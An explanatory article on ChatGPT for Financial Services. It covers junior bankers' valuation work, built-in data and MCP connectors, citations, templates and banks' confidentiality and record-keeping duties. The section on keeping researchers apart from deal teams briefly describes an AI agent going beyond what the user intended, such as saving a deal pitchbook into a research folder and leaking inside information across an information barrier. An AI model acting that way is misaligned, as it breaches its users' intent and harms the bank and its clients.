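# ChatGPT for Financial Services: OpenAI's Tools for Bankers and Financial Workers

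## The work of junior bankers and the September 2026 launch

ChatGPT for Financial Services is a version of the chatbot ChatGPT for investment bankers and for analysts who write research on listed companies. OpenAI, the US company that develops ChatGPT, launched it on 10 September 2026. A banker can ask it about a company in ordinary language. The program then looks up figures in financial databases, cites its sources, and can turn the result into a spreadsheet or slides in the bank's own format. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), credits two Wall Street firms, Morgan Stanley and Evercore, with shaping the product.

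Banks have long given this kind of work to their most junior staff. OpenAI's claims about the product are hard to judge without some idea of how the work is done.

### From company research to pitchbook

Investment banks advise companies on large transactions, such as buying a competitor, selling a division or issuing shares. They usually earn much of their fee only if the deal goes through, so bankers spend a lot of time proposing ideas to clients who may never act on them. Equity research departments are often part of the same banks but serve investors. Their analysts follow a group of listed companies, forecast earnings and publish notes on whether the shares look cheap or expensive.

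On the advisory side, analysts and associates do the preparation. CNBC, quoted by Slashdot in *OpenAI Targets Work of Wall Street Junior Bankers* (2026), described them as recent college graduates whom banks employ "to research deals and create pitchbooks". A pitchbook is a slide presentation that a bank uses to propose a deal or advise a client. El Chmouri reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (2025) that analysts typically spend more than 80 hours a week at their desks while a deal is live. They spend some of that time building detailed spreadsheets and some making small changes to slides at a senior colleague's request, then revising those changes.

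Suppose a bank wants to suggest that a client buy a smaller rival. The junior banker starts with company research, reading the rival's annual reports, regulatory filings, transcripts of its calls with investors, and recent news. The banker takes a set of figures from this material. The one bankers use most is EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which measures what a business earns from its operations. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the price of past investments over several years. Leaving out these charges, along with interest and tax, makes it easier to compare companies that have borrowed different amounts or pay tax in different countries.

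Adjusted EBITDA adds back costs that someone has judged unusual. If the rival's EBITDA was $100 million last year after it spent $20 million closing a factory, its adjusted EBITDA could be $120 million. Whether the closure was unusual is a matter of opinion, and the adjustment is harder to justify if the company closes a factory every other year. OpenAI illustrates the product with the example of a banker who inspects the notes behind an adjusted EBITDA figure, sees which costs the company left out, and decides how to use the number in a valuation.

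The banker next chooses comparable companies, which are listed businesses similar enough to the target that their market prices help estimate its worth. For each one, the banker divides enterprise value (the market value of the shares plus debt, less cash) by EBITDA. If the peers trade at about ten times EBITDA, the target in the example is worth roughly $1 billion on unadjusted EBITDA and $1.2 billion on the adjusted figure, so a $20 million judgement about a factory adds $200 million to the valuation. The choice of peers matters as much, since a banker who wants a higher number can often justify including a company that trades at a higher multiple.

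A discounted cash flow valuation estimates what a business is worth from the cash it should generate in future. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the banker divides the cash flow expected in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual return that investors would demand for the risk, and then adds up the results. If cash flow grows at a steady rate g for ever, the sum equals next year's cash flow divided by (r − g). With $60 million next year, growth of 2% and a required return of 8%, the business is worth $1 billion. At a required return of 9%, it is worth about $857 million. In real models, bankers forecast the first five or ten years separately and use a similar formula for the years after that, but the results are sensitive to the same assumptions.

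In a leveraged buyout, the buyer, usually a private equity fund, pays for a company largely with borrowed money, which the company then repays from its own cash. Suppose a fund pays $1.2 billion, using $700 million of debt and $500 million of its own money. Five years later it sells the company for $1.3 billion, with $400 million of debt still outstanding. The fund keeps $900 million, which is 1.8 times what it invested, or a return of about 12.5% a year. A fund that wants 20% a year would have to pay less or borrow more. Bankers use this calculation to estimate how much such a fund could bid against their client.

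All of this is kept in a spreadsheet model. The core is often a three-statement model, in which formulas link the income statement, the balance sheet and the cash flow statement, so changing one sales assumption also changes profit, debt and cash. The banker puts charts and tables from the model into the pitchbook and writes the argument around them. An equity research analyst follows much the same steps to produce a research note. In both cases, a wrong figure copied from a filing at the start will carry through to the multiple, the valuation and the slide, and look a little more authoritative at each step. Checking is therefore a large part of the job, and a tool that writes quickly but leaves checking as slow as before would save less time than it appears to in a demonstration.

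### OpenAI's earlier work in finance

OpenAI had worked with a different part of Morgan Stanley before, on a system for financial advisors, who manage private clients' money. According to OpenAI, the bank tested the system's answers daily against a standing set of sample questions to find weaknesses, and discussed with OpenAI how to make document retrieval more accurate. Kaitlin Elliott, who leads Morgan Stanley's firm-wide work on generative AI, said that follow-ups with clients that once took days now happened within hours. Her statement is a customer testimonial on OpenAI's website, and it concerns looking up information for advisors, a simpler task than valuing a company. The daily testing is probably a more useful precedent than the reported time savings.

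By autumn 2025, OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models under the code name Project Mercury, El Chmouri reported for Bloomberg. Participants had worked at firms including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Evercore and KKR, and some were still business school students. Each contractor wrote prompts in simple terms and built about one Excel financial model a week for transactions such as restructurings and initial public offerings. A reviewer commented on the model, the contractor fixed the problems, and the finished version went into OpenAI's systems. The instructions also covered the industry's formatting conventions, including margin sizes and italics for percentages.

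Applicants had to complete an interview of about 20 minutes with an AI chatbot, a test on financial statements, and a modelling test. Participants had early access to the AI that OpenAI was building to take over entry-level tasks.

Bloomberg based its account on documents and one unnamed person who knew the project. OpenAI did not dispute the account or discuss its details. A spokesperson said that the company uses experts to improve and evaluate its models in many domains, and that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay them. OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention Mercury, so we can only guess how much it contributed to the September 2026 product. The project does show that OpenAI thought its models lacked examples of investment banks' working spreadsheets, which are confidential, unlike the many annual reports that are public. Paying former bankers to build new spreadsheets is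 a way around that.

OpenAI also offers banks, asset managers and insurers the *Solution Kit for Financial Services*, a collection of ready-made prompts and guides. *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the company's first real piece of software for the field on 5 March 2026, an add-in that puts ChatGPT inside a workbook. A user can describe a model in plain language and have ChatGPT build it with live formulas, or ask why an output changed and get an answer with links to the relevant cells. The add-in changes nothing without the user's permission. On the same day, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to several financial data providers, including Moody's, MSCI and Dow Jones Factiva.

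The add-in ran on GPT-5.4, which scored 87.3% on an internal OpenAI benchmark of investment banking tasks, such as building a three-statement model with proper formatting and citations. The earlier GPT-5 scored 43.7%. Because OpenAI designed and scored the test itself, the improvement between its models is more informative than the score alone. OpenAI said at the time that users might have to tidy the formatting and that complex formulas might need manual work. ChatGPT for Google Sheets followed in April, and by 5 May both versions were out of beta and running on GPT-5.5.

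In July, OpenAI advertised for an investment banking expert to help it identify valuable uses of AI in finance, at a salary of around $200,000 (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI is looking for a 'Subject Matter Expert in Investment Banking'*). Because the launch was only two months away, whoever took the job could have had little influence on the first version. The hire looks more like preparation for later versions.

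### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Financial Services only to "eligible financial institutions", beginning with investment banking and equity research, whereas the March tools were open to many kinds of customers, including individual subscribers. According to OpenAI, its early work with Morgan Stanley and Evercore led it to start with these fields, and the banks' teams had two main complaints: reliable data was hard to access, and AI tools did not produce good enough documents. The product's main features address those complaints by providing licensed data that OpenAI hosts itself and letting banks load their Excel, Word and PowerPoint templates in advance.

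The two design partners are quite different businesses. Morgan Stanley is one of the largest American investment banks and also trades securities and manages private wealth. Evercore describes itself as an independent investment banking advisory firm, and its main business is advising on deals. In its launch statement, Morgan Stanley said it was working with OpenAI on how it researches companies, develops analysis and prepares advice, and that the result for the bank was "a product increasingly informed by our people, our methods". The statement includes no figures for hours saved or errors avoided.

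The partnership will continue after the launch. OpenAI says that the partners' work will inform further training of its models, improvements to the product and its expansion into other financial services. Morgan Stanley gets a tool that fits its habits, but some of what OpenAI learns there will presumably also reach competitors that buy the same product.

Accounts of the launch differ on how new the product is. OpenAI calls it "a tailored ChatGPT Work experience", ChatGPT Work being its general workplace version. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report on OpenAI's press briefing, calls it "a distinct offering from ChatGPT Work" but adds that many features come from the older product. Both descriptions can be true, because the software is largely the same but the terms of access differ. Even with a ChatGPT Work licence, a bank needs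 a ChatGPT Enterprise account, the company-wide subscription with security and administration controls, and must then talk to OpenAI directly to get clearance.

### Turley's account of OpenAI's aims

Nick Turley, the OpenAI vice president in charge of ChatGPT, led the briefing. He also played a big part in developing the product, according to *OpenAI targets Wall Street bankers with a new version of ChatGPT* (Wheatley, 2026). He named finance as one of OpenAI's priority industries, along with software engineering and cybersecurity. "This is the canonical product we are hoping the industry adopts," he said. Forlini reported that OpenAI hopes ChatGPT for Financial Services will be "the one product" that banks with tens of thousands of employees ever need.

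OpenAI's written announcement is more modest. In it, the company describes the product as one of several ways it serves finance, and accepts that the industry will need "a range of solutions", including programs that banks and other developers build on OpenAI's models. At launch, the product also falls well short of serving a whole bank, since it doesn't cover lending, trading or insurance. Turley's phrase is best read as a commercial ambition. OpenAI competes for the same customers with companies including Anthropic, which released a finance version of its Claude model in 2025, and business customers matter more to OpenAI than they used to. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in August that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *OpenAI推出金融版ChatGPT，瞄准华尔街初级银行家“饭碗”* (2026). The company was also preparing for a possible stock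 market listing.

Turley said OpenAI was "effectively teaching ChatGPT to research like an analyst" and to back up its conclusions like one, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. In a live demonstration, he had the product analyse a possible takeover target and produce a PowerPoint deck in a bank's house style. He told reporters that it is easy to make slides that look good but much harder to make slides that make sense. To do that, ChatGPT had to choose the relevant peers, pull share prices into a spreadsheet, check the chart against the data, and explain why the shares had fallen and then recovered.

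OpenAI's example is a fair summary of a junior banker's afternoon, and it rightly presents the choice of peers and the explanation as the hard parts. But it is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose the example and a single successful run doesn't show how often the product picks the wrong peers. Turley made a similar point when he spoke of the gap between "what looks good in a demo" and output that people can use, and said that OpenAI relied on the experts at its partner firms to close it.

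He also compared the product to Microsoft Excel, which let bankers do better analysis faster. When reporters asked whether banks would now hire fewer juniors, he spoke of making each employee more productive. 凤凰网 also reported that OpenAI plans tailored versions of ChatGPT for several other industries.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI launched the product without publishing a price, explaining what makes an institution eligible, or listing the countries where it would be sold. Turley said that demand was very strong but, 凤凰网 reported, declined to name the banks that had signed up, so outsiders cannot check his claim. Morgan Stanley and Evercore were the only banks that OpenAI named as partners, and helping to design the product does not mean that they have rolled it out to all their bankers.

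As of late November 2026, OpenAI's web page for financial customers still lists no price, eligibility rules or regions. OpenAI's help centre now has a guide to setting up the product and an article on token-based billing for some ChatGPT Enterprise agreements. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and customers on these agreements pay for usage as well as for each seat. This could matter to a bank, because users of the product can set GPT-6 Astra to low, medium or high effort, and Forlini noted that higher effort uses more tokens and costs more. OpenAI has not said publicly whether banks that buy the product will pay this way.

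The web page quotes one customer, Amr Ellabban, head of AI at the investment firm Hg, who says the technology has freed the firm's professionals for judgement and debate. The quotation comes from a statement OpenAI published in March with ChatGPT for Excel, six months before ChatGPT for Financial Services went on sale.

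## How the product finds data, cites it and builds documents

ChatGPT for Financial Services has the familiar chat window with a few extra switches for financial data. In a statement that Forlini quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a first assessment of a possible acquisition target. OpenAI says the product compares the target with its peers, tests how revenue growth would affect the valuation, and turns the analysis into an editable model or pitchbook.

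To turn the question into slides, the software has to choose sources, retrieve figures, calculate with them and record where each figure came from. GPT-6 Astra already reads documents and does calculations in other OpenAI products. For banks, OpenAI has mainly changed how the model gets data, how bankers can trace a figure, and what the finished documents look like.

### Built-in data

The banker first picks sources from a menu. OpenAI includes some datasets with the product, from providers such as Daloopa, which extracts figures from company filings, and Crunchbase, which covers private companies, their investors and their acquisitions. It also includes LSEG News, from the London Stock Exchange Group, and data on private companies and investment funds from PitchBook. Together, the included datasets cover financial statements, earnings call transcripts, company fundamentals and private firms.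 A bank doesn't have to sign separate contracts for them or set up any connections.

OpenAI keeps this data on its own servers and indexes it. It has not described the index in detail, but such systems usually split each document into passages and tables in advance and record the company, period and page for each piece. When the banker asks about the target's profit margin, such a system searches the index for the most relevant pieces and passes them to the model. Because OpenAI runs the whole process, it can see which searches fail and change the index. OpenAI says it hosts the data itself to improve retrieval and shorten waiting times.

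Built-in data may be less complete than a subscription. OpenAI refers to "datasets from" its providers, which need not mean their entire databases, and its announcement doesn't list the fields included. Crunchbase describes its data as continuously updated, but OpenAI hasn't said how quickly updates reach its own copy. PitchBook also offers its licence holders a Premium Connector for ChatGPT, which may well give them more data than the built-in version. If a search of the built-in data finds no funding round for a private target, there may still have been one.

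Hosted data also excludes the bank's own files and anything the target company has disclosed in confidence. To use those, the product needs a connection to wherever they are stored.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

OpenAI offers more than 50 such links, which it calls connectors. Datasite runs online data rooms where sellers show confidential documents to bidders, and Box stores company files. Intapp makes software that professional firms use to track clients and deals, and Preqin sells data on private investment funds.

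Connectors usually rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that LSEG (2025) says was pioneered by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. With MCP, a data provider can build one server that ChatGPT, Claude and other AI programs can all use, instead of writing a separate link for each.

An MCP server gives the model a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. Anthropic's *MSCI Connector*, a page in the company's directory for Claude, lists more than 20 tools for data from MSCI, a provider of stock indexes and risk analysis. The tools include "search_index_datapoints", "fetch_index_data" and "fetch_index_timeseries". The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the name of an index and a range of dates. The server checks that the user has permission to see the data, runs the query and returns the result. The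 model then answers the user or calls another tool.

The provider therefore keeps its database and sends out only the results of each query. S&P Global, which sells the Capital IQ financial database, launched its ChatGPT connector in February. It said at the time that the arrangement gives models access to its datasets without exposing them for training (S&P Global, 2026).

Each step can go wrong. The three MSCI tools have similar names, so the model might call the one that returns a whole series when it needs only one day's index level. It might ask for calendar 2025 when the company's financial year ends in June, or search for a group and get its subsidiary. It might also request a full balance sheet when it needs a single line. Everything the model retrieves takes up room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can work on at once, so unnecessary data raises the cost and leaves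 less space for the rest of the job. Ordinary software faults, such as an expired login or a server that responds too slowly, can also cause failures.

OpenAI concedes in its announcement that MCP connectors can be hard to use effectively. Data companies, which also sell solutions to the problem, agree. Kensho's *S&P Global AI Data Portal*, a product page from S&P Global's AI subsidiary, attributes slow results to "retries, redundant calls and broad data pulls". Banks also had to do a lot of engineering to build reliable links. According to Kensho, RBC Capital Markets connected the portal to an AI platform for 8,000 bankers in 30 days, a sixth of the time the bank had estimated.

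S&P Global now offers two kinds of retrieval. Deterministic Retrieval has more than 35 tools for direct, structured queries and uses no AI on S&P Global's side. ChatGPT has to choose the right tool, but the same query gives the same result. Adaptive Retrieval, which S&P Global (2026) launched in July, accepts questions in ordinary language. More than 15 AI agents at S&P Global split up the question, query several datasets and assemble an answer. For the acquisition target, a banker could use Deterministic Retrieval to look up last year's revenue and Adaptive Retrieval to compare the target's margins with what its competitors' managers said about prices. Adaptive Retrieval makes ChatGPT less likely to pick the wrong tool, but S&P Global's agents can also misinterpret the question, and it is harder for a banker to see how they interpreted it.

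In the summer of 2026, an S&P Global executive told A-Team Insight, a trade publication, that Adaptive Retrieval was available in Claude and Google's Gemini Enterprise, while ChatGPT had only deterministic retrieval. ChatGPT had both by late November, according to Kensho.

OpenAI says it also optimised popular connectors for reliability, including those of S&P Global and the data company FactSet, through "automated evaluation and iteration". This presumably means running many test requests, finding the ones that failed and adjusting the connector or the model's instructions. OpenAI published no failure rates from before or after the work, so a bank would have to run its own test questions to see how much has improved.

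### Existing subscriptions and shared sign-in

Most large banks already pay for several financial databases, and their bankers will want to use them inside ChatGPT. So far, they have had to log in to each provider separately. Kensho's *ChatGPT Remote MCP Integration*, an undated set-up guide, tells users to find the S&P Global app in ChatGPT, click to connect it, and log in with credentials that Kensho emails them. S&P Global's *ChatGPT* (2026), a marketplace listing for the app, says that a user's Capital IQ credentials do not give access to it and refers customers to their account team. A bank that already pays for the data may therefore still need to arrange separate access before its bankers can use it in ChatGPT.

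OpenAI wants to remove this obstacle with shared sign-in. In September it said it was working on the feature with S&P Capital IQ, LSEG, MSCI, the news archive Dow Jones Factiva and the credit-rating company Moody's. Once it works, a provider will recognise the banker from the ChatGPT login, check which data the firm's subscription allows that person to see, and open it automatically.

Shared sign-in changes how the provider identifies the user. The data will probably still come through a connector, since S&P Global says it will supply the product through its two existing retrieval methods. A banker would have one less password to enter, but the model could still retrieve data for the wrong year.

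Shared sign-in appears to be unfinished. In September OpenAI wrote only that it was "working with" the five providers. In late November neither its web page for financial customers nor Kensho's page mentioned the feature, although Kensho's listed the ChatGPT connectors that already worked. A bank introducing the product now will probably need separate logins for at least some of its subscriptions. For example, *LSEG Links Its Market Feeds to ChatGPT*, a Finance Magnates article published before LSEG's connector was introduced in December 2025, reported that users would log in with their own LSEG credentials.

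A subscription may also limit which AI systems can process the data. MSCI's *Approved AI List for AI Contract Supplement* permits limited use of its services with named corporate AI systems, including ChatGPT Enterprise, subject to an additional contract. Shared sign-in can therefore help only if the firm has the right to pass the data to a chatbot as well as the banker's right to read it on screen.

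It is unclear whether this applies to Bloomberg, whose terminals are standard equipment on trading floors. Forlini reported that banks can connect existing subscriptions from companies "such as Bloomberg or FactSet", and Wheatley named the same two. Both reporters drew on OpenAI's press briefing, so their accounts are not independent. OpenAI's written announcement mentions FactSet but not Bloomberg. It lists only a handful of the 50 or more connectors, though, so a Bloomberg link may exist, perhaps with limits on what it can retrieve. A bank that depends on Bloomberg data should get a written answer from OpenAI and Bloomberg before it buys.

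### How citations work

Bankers need to be able to check the model's figures, which is hard when a citation only links to a 200-page annual report. For built-in data, OpenAI promises citations to the specific table or passage, with the supporting text highlighted.

Hosting the data makes it fairly simple to link a figure to its source. If the index records that a table comes from page 87 of a filing, that location can stay attached to the figure while the model works with it. When the banker clicks the citation, the product opens its own copy of the filing at that page. Through a connector, ChatGPT receives only what the provider's server sends. If the server returns 100 with the label "EBITDA, 2025", ChatGPT can name the provider as its source but has no page to open or row to highlight.

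But a provider can send more than that. Kensho says its citations lead to the exact paragraph of an annual report, call transcript or research note. When a number comes from a database, Kensho also shows the SQL database query that produced it, so the user can see which filters applied and run the query again. Hosting is therefore one way to get precise citations, and it lets OpenAI offer them in the same form across all its built-in datasets. With connectors, the quality depends on each provider. S&P Global's links open in its own desktop program, outside ChatGPT.

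Even a precise citation can be wrong. A model may cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim, or cite the right table but take the number from the wrong column. Citations make these errors quicker to find if someone checks the source, but measuring how often they happen requires tests with known answers.

### An invented example of adjusted EBITDA

In a hypothetical example, an acquisition target reports EBITDA of $100 million for last year. It adds back $12 million of restructuring costs and $5 million for settling a lawsuit, describing both as unusual, which brings adjusted EBITDA to $117 million. The banker thinks similar companies are worth about ten times adjusted EBITDA, so the target would be worth about $1.17 billion.

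The product presents the $117 million with a citation. The banker clicks the citation and sees the company's reconciliation, a table that starts from a standard accounting figure and lists every adjustment. Within a minute, the banker can confirm that the three numbers match the filing, add up, and cover the same twelve months in the same currency. The notes below the table describe what the company spent the $12 million on.

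Suppose the notes mention a programme to close warehouses. The banker asks the product for the same line in earlier filings and finds restructuring costs of $11 million two years earlier and $13 million one year earlier. The citations support all these figures, which suggest that closing warehouses is a normal part of how this company operates. If the banker treats the restructuring as a yearly cost and adds back only the lawsuit, adjusted EBITDA falls to $105 million and the value to $1,050 million.

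| | Restructuring treated as unusual | Restructuring treated as a yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reported EBITDA | 100 | 100 |
| Restructuring added back | 12 | 0 |
| Lawsuit added back | 5 | 5 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 117 | 105 |
| Value at ten times adjusted EBITDA | 1,170 | 1,050 |

*Invented figures, in millions of dollars.*

The two valuations differ by $120 million, though both use correctly cited numbers. No passage in a filing can show which one is better. The company may have only one warehouse left to close, in which case three years of costs are a poor guide to the fourth. A buyer that plans to merge the two distribution networks might expect even higher costs at first. Whether to treat the lawsuit as a one-time cost is also a matter of judgment, because some businesses settle one nearly every year.

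The multiple of ten also depends on whether the peers' EBITDA is adjusted, which is easier to miss. Suppose a peer has an enterprise value of $1,000 million, EBITDA of $90 million and adjusted EBITDA of $100 million, and the whole difference is restructuring. It trades at ten times adjusted EBITDA but about 11.1 times unadjusted EBITDA. A banker who removes the restructuring add-back for the target but not for the peers is comparing two different measures and will value the target too low. Citations help if the banker also opens every peer's reconciliation. A model could do this tedious work well if someone thinks to ask for it.

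Citations don't show what an answer leaves out, either. If the target also made $8 million from selling a building and included it in EBITDA, a careful analyst would subtract it. But the company has little reason to list that gain as an adjustment, and a product that relies on the company's list may omit it. The valuation would then be $80 million too high, even if every citation were accurate.

### Spreadsheets, slides and dashboards

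The banker will want to see the calculation as well as the result, so the spreadsheet needs working formulas. If the cell for adjusted EBITDA holds a formula that adds three other cells, the banker can change the restructuring add-back from 12 to 0 and see the value drop from $117 million to $105 million. If the cell contains only the number 117, it won't update and doesn't show how the figure was calculated. OpenAI says the product creates editable models, and its earlier Excel add-in builds them with live formulas. A sensible first check on any generated workbook is to change one input and see whether everything that depends on it updates.

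Bank administrators upload the firm's templates through a special page and publish them to the teams that use them. The product fills in the templates to make valuation models, research notes and pitchbooks in the house style. Joseph Kim, who leads work on the product at OpenAI, told reporters that a new intern would have all of this ready on the first day. Templates should reduce the late-night corrections to fonts and margins that junior bankers complain about. They could also make a weak argument harder to spot, because even a rough first draft would look polished.

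Late changes need particular care. When the banker corrects the add-back in Excel, a slide that already shows $1,170 million keeps the old number unless someone has linked it to the workbook or recreates it. Bankers had this problem long before AI, but a tool that produces many slides at once gives them more slides to check.

The product also makes interactive charts whose data and sources the user can open. One example from OpenAI is a value bridge, which breaks down an investor's gain from a leveraged buyout by cause. In the buyout described earlier, the fund turned $500 million into $900 million. A value bridge would attribute $300 million of the $400 million gain to repaid debt and $100 million to the higher sale price.

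ChatGPT can also build simple web-based dashboards. Kim suggested that these might be easier to use than a spreadsheet for simulating how different conditions affect a forecast, and said that OpenAI was looking for new ways to do the work as well as faster ones. A dashboard for the earlier discounted cash flow example could have a slider for long-term growth. Moving it from 2% to 3% would raise the value from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Clients would probably understand this faster than a grid of numbers. Reviewers may like it less, because bankers know how to trace a formula from cell to cell and few can read the code behind a web page. The spreadsheet will likely remain the official version for work that a colleague has to approve.

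### Effort, speed and the current model

Before sending the request, the banker chooses an effort setting. At higher settings, the model generally reasons longer and checks more before it answers, which OpenAI told reporters could improve the output. Low effort should be enough to look up last year's revenue, while high effort is better suited to choosing peers and reading the notes to their accounts.

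The extra cost depends on how many tokens the job uses. For example, if high effort used four times as many tokens as low effort at the same price per token, the job would cost four times as much. OpenAI has not given an actual ratio for the product. Administrators can set monthly limits for users and groups, and OpenAI offers budgets and spending alerts for a whole workspace. A bank may want to compare the settings on a few of its own tasks before it lets everyone choose the highest.

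At the briefing, OpenAI showed a few sample slides that it said had taken GPT-6 Astra about ten minutes to make. Forlini pointed out that this is slow for a chatbot but could be faster than making a presentation from scratch. The figure covers only a few slides that OpenAI selected and leaves out the time a person would need to check them.

OpenAI says it will train its models to "find, interpret, and use" the built-in data as the best analysts can. It plans to do this through post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a very large body of general text. In the invented example, a well-trained model might look up earlier restructuring costs without being asked and warn the banker that they recur. OpenAI describes this as a future improvement and has given no date for it, so buyers should judge the product without it.

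The model behind the product may already have changed. OpenAI said at launch that newer models would be available in it as they came out. Chepkova (2026), in *OpenAI Builds Finance-Focused ChatGPT for Banks and Analysts*, took this to mean that they would replace GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which began to roll out in ChatGPT Work on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The finance product is a version of ChatGPT Work, so its users may have received GPT-6.1 Terra too, but OpenAI's page for financial customers named no model in late November.

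A bank should find out which model it is getting and whether it can delay a change, because a new model may be better on average but handle a particular template or connector worse. Morgan Stanley's daily tests of its earlier system for financial advisors would catch such problems, and a bank could run similar tests on a few dozen valuations whose correct inputs it already knows.

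## Confidentiality controls and the rules banks must meet

News of a secret takeover can move a share price, so investment banks restrict who can see the documents for each deal, and they must be able to show regulators that the restrictions work. ChatGPT for Financial Services includes the security and administration settings of ChatGPT Enterprise, which make several of these duties easier to meet. The bank still has to choose and check the settings, and it is responsible for any failure.

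In the United States, investment bankers and equity researchers usually work for a broker-dealer, a firm licensed to deal in securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes the main rules for broker-dealers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds, adds its own rules and inspects the firms. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervise banks. Morgan Stanley owns both banks and broker-dealers, so all four oversee it. Evercore is mainly an advisory firm, so its main regulators are the SEC and FINRA.

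No regulator is known to have commented on the product, but FINRA has published guidance on tools of this kind. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, describes a section on generative AI that is much longer than the previous year's and includes FINRA's first discussion of AI agents. FINRA made no new rules. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it reminded firms that existing rules can apply to generative AI, including those on supervision, communications and record-keeping. GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI* adds that inspections in 2026 would follow the themes of FINRA's report.

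### Confidential deal information

Material non-public information is confidential information that could move a security's price. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires broker-dealers to write and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of this information. A firm can break this rule even if nobody trades on the information.

The most basic control is the login. With single sign-on, employees log in to ChatGPT through the bank's own identity system, so the bank can require the same checks it uses for email. OpenAI also supports SCIM, a standard that lets the bank's staff directory create and remove ChatGPT accounts automatically. When a banker resigns, access can end the same day if someone updates the directory. But directories record departments and job titles, not who is currently on a deal team, which is what determines access to a merger's files.

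OpenAI encrypts the firm's data in storage and in transit, which protects it if someone copies a disk or intercepts a connection. Encryption doesn't stop an employee with a valid login and too many permissions from seeing data they shouldn't, which is the more likely problem inside a bank.

OpenAI also promises not to train its models on business data "by default". A customer could still agree to something else, so a bank should find out which settings or contract terms could change the default, and who at the bank controls them. The promise covers only training. OpenAI still has to store and process the data, so the bank also needs to know when OpenAI's staff could read a conversation, for example to investigate abuse or fix a fault. OpenAI hasn't explained what its design partners will contribute to the further training of its models, though it could be only expert feedback.

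None of these protections helps if a banker pastes a deal document into a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, an index of help articles, lists workspace blocking, which lets a company restrict the ChatGPT workspaces its staff can use. Another feature accepts connections only from internet addresses the company trusts. But a bank can't block a personal phone on a private connection. Debevoise suggests giving employees approved tools, since people with a good one at work have less reason to use their own.

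### Keeping researchers apart from deal teams

FINRA's Rule 2241 protects equity research from pressure by investment bankers, who may want favourable coverage of a client. It prohibits bankers from reviewing research reports before publication and requires firms to shield researchers with information barriers or similar safeguards. The barriers also keep deal secrets from researchers, who might reveal them in a forecast.

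OpenAI lets a bank create several workspaces, each with its own users, and says banks can use them to enforce information barriers. In a hypothetical case, Alder, a listed manufacturer, secretly plans to offer $50 a share for its rival Birch, which trades at $38. A banker advising Alder uses the product to value Birch, while a researcher who covers Birch at the same bank uses it to write about the company's latest results. If the researcher learned of the bid and raised Birch's forecast share price, investors might guess that a bid was planned.

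In a single workspace, the secret could easily leak. The banker might put the valuation in a shared project, or the researcher might ask ChatGPT for everything the firm knows about Birch. OpenAI's Company Knowledge plugin is designed to answer such questions from the sources available to the user. With two workspaces, the researcher should not be able to see the banker's chats and uploads, as long as the bank gives neither person access to both.

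Files outside ChatGPT are harder to separate. Both workspaces may connect to the bank's files in Box. If someone has mistakenly opened the Alder folder to all staff, the researcher's ChatGPT could find the valuation there. The same mistake could have happened before AI, but the researcher would have had to find the folder by chance, whereas a search for "Birch" could now find it in seconds. The bank therefore has to correct the permissions in Box before it connects either workspace.

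Administrators can also limit the damage by choosing which apps each role may use, according to OpenAI's guide to app controls. A researcher does not need Datasite's data rooms, so the bank can leave that connector out of the research role. It can let the deal team read from Datasite but not write to it.

Write permissions need attention because they let information out of the workspace. For example, the banker might ask ChatGPT to save the finished pitchbook, and it might choose an existing folder named "Birch" that belongs to the research department. According to Deschamps Marquis, a lawyer at Borden Ladner Gervais, FINRA's concerns about AI agents include that they may go beyond what the user intended and disclose sensitive information unintentionally. With write actions off, the banker has to save the file by hand, which is slower but lets the banker choose the folder. OpenAI says administrators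 can switch "supported" actions on and off. For an app without that support, a bank may have to either allow the whole connector or block it.

The secret can also leave the bank in a query. When the banker uses a connector to look up Birch's debts, the data provider receives the query. Banks have left such traces in financial databases for decades and rely on confidentiality terms in their contracts. But a provider that accepts questions in ordinary language might receive "What could Alder pay for Birch at $50 a share?" instead of a request for one balance sheet. A bank can tell its staff to use code names, but the model writes the query, so the bank should check what its connectors send. Searches of data hosted by OpenAI don't expose the query to the provider, though OpenAI still handles them.

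Information can cross the barrier in the other direction too. If the researcher keeps a draft note in a folder that the deal team can read, the banker's ChatGPT might quote it in a valuation. The banker would then have seen unpublished research without asking for it, and the bank might have to explain to FINRA how that happened.

Some people legitimately work on both sides, such as compliance officers who investigate both departments and technicians who maintain both workspaces. OpenAI describes a tenant as a company's shared administrative environment for identity settings, so separate workspaces may still have administrators in common. EU and UK rules require firms to list everyone with access to inside information about a deal, and an administrator who can open the Alder team's chats may well belong on that list.

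Banks sometimes bring a researcher onto a deal for a few weeks, usually with the compliance department's approval. The researcher needs access to the banker's workspace during that time and must lose it afterwards. Software can make both changes quickly, but only a compliance officer can decide when the researcher may publish on Birch again. Workspace settings also can't stop the banker from mentioning Alder in conversation, so banks will continue to monitor their employees' trading and check research on companies involved in secret deals.

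### Keeping records and the meaning of "supported" logs

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, with easy access for the first two. An electronic archive must either prevent anyone from altering or erasing records or keep an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the originals. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, including Morgan Stanley, for failing to preserve text messages in which employees discussed business.

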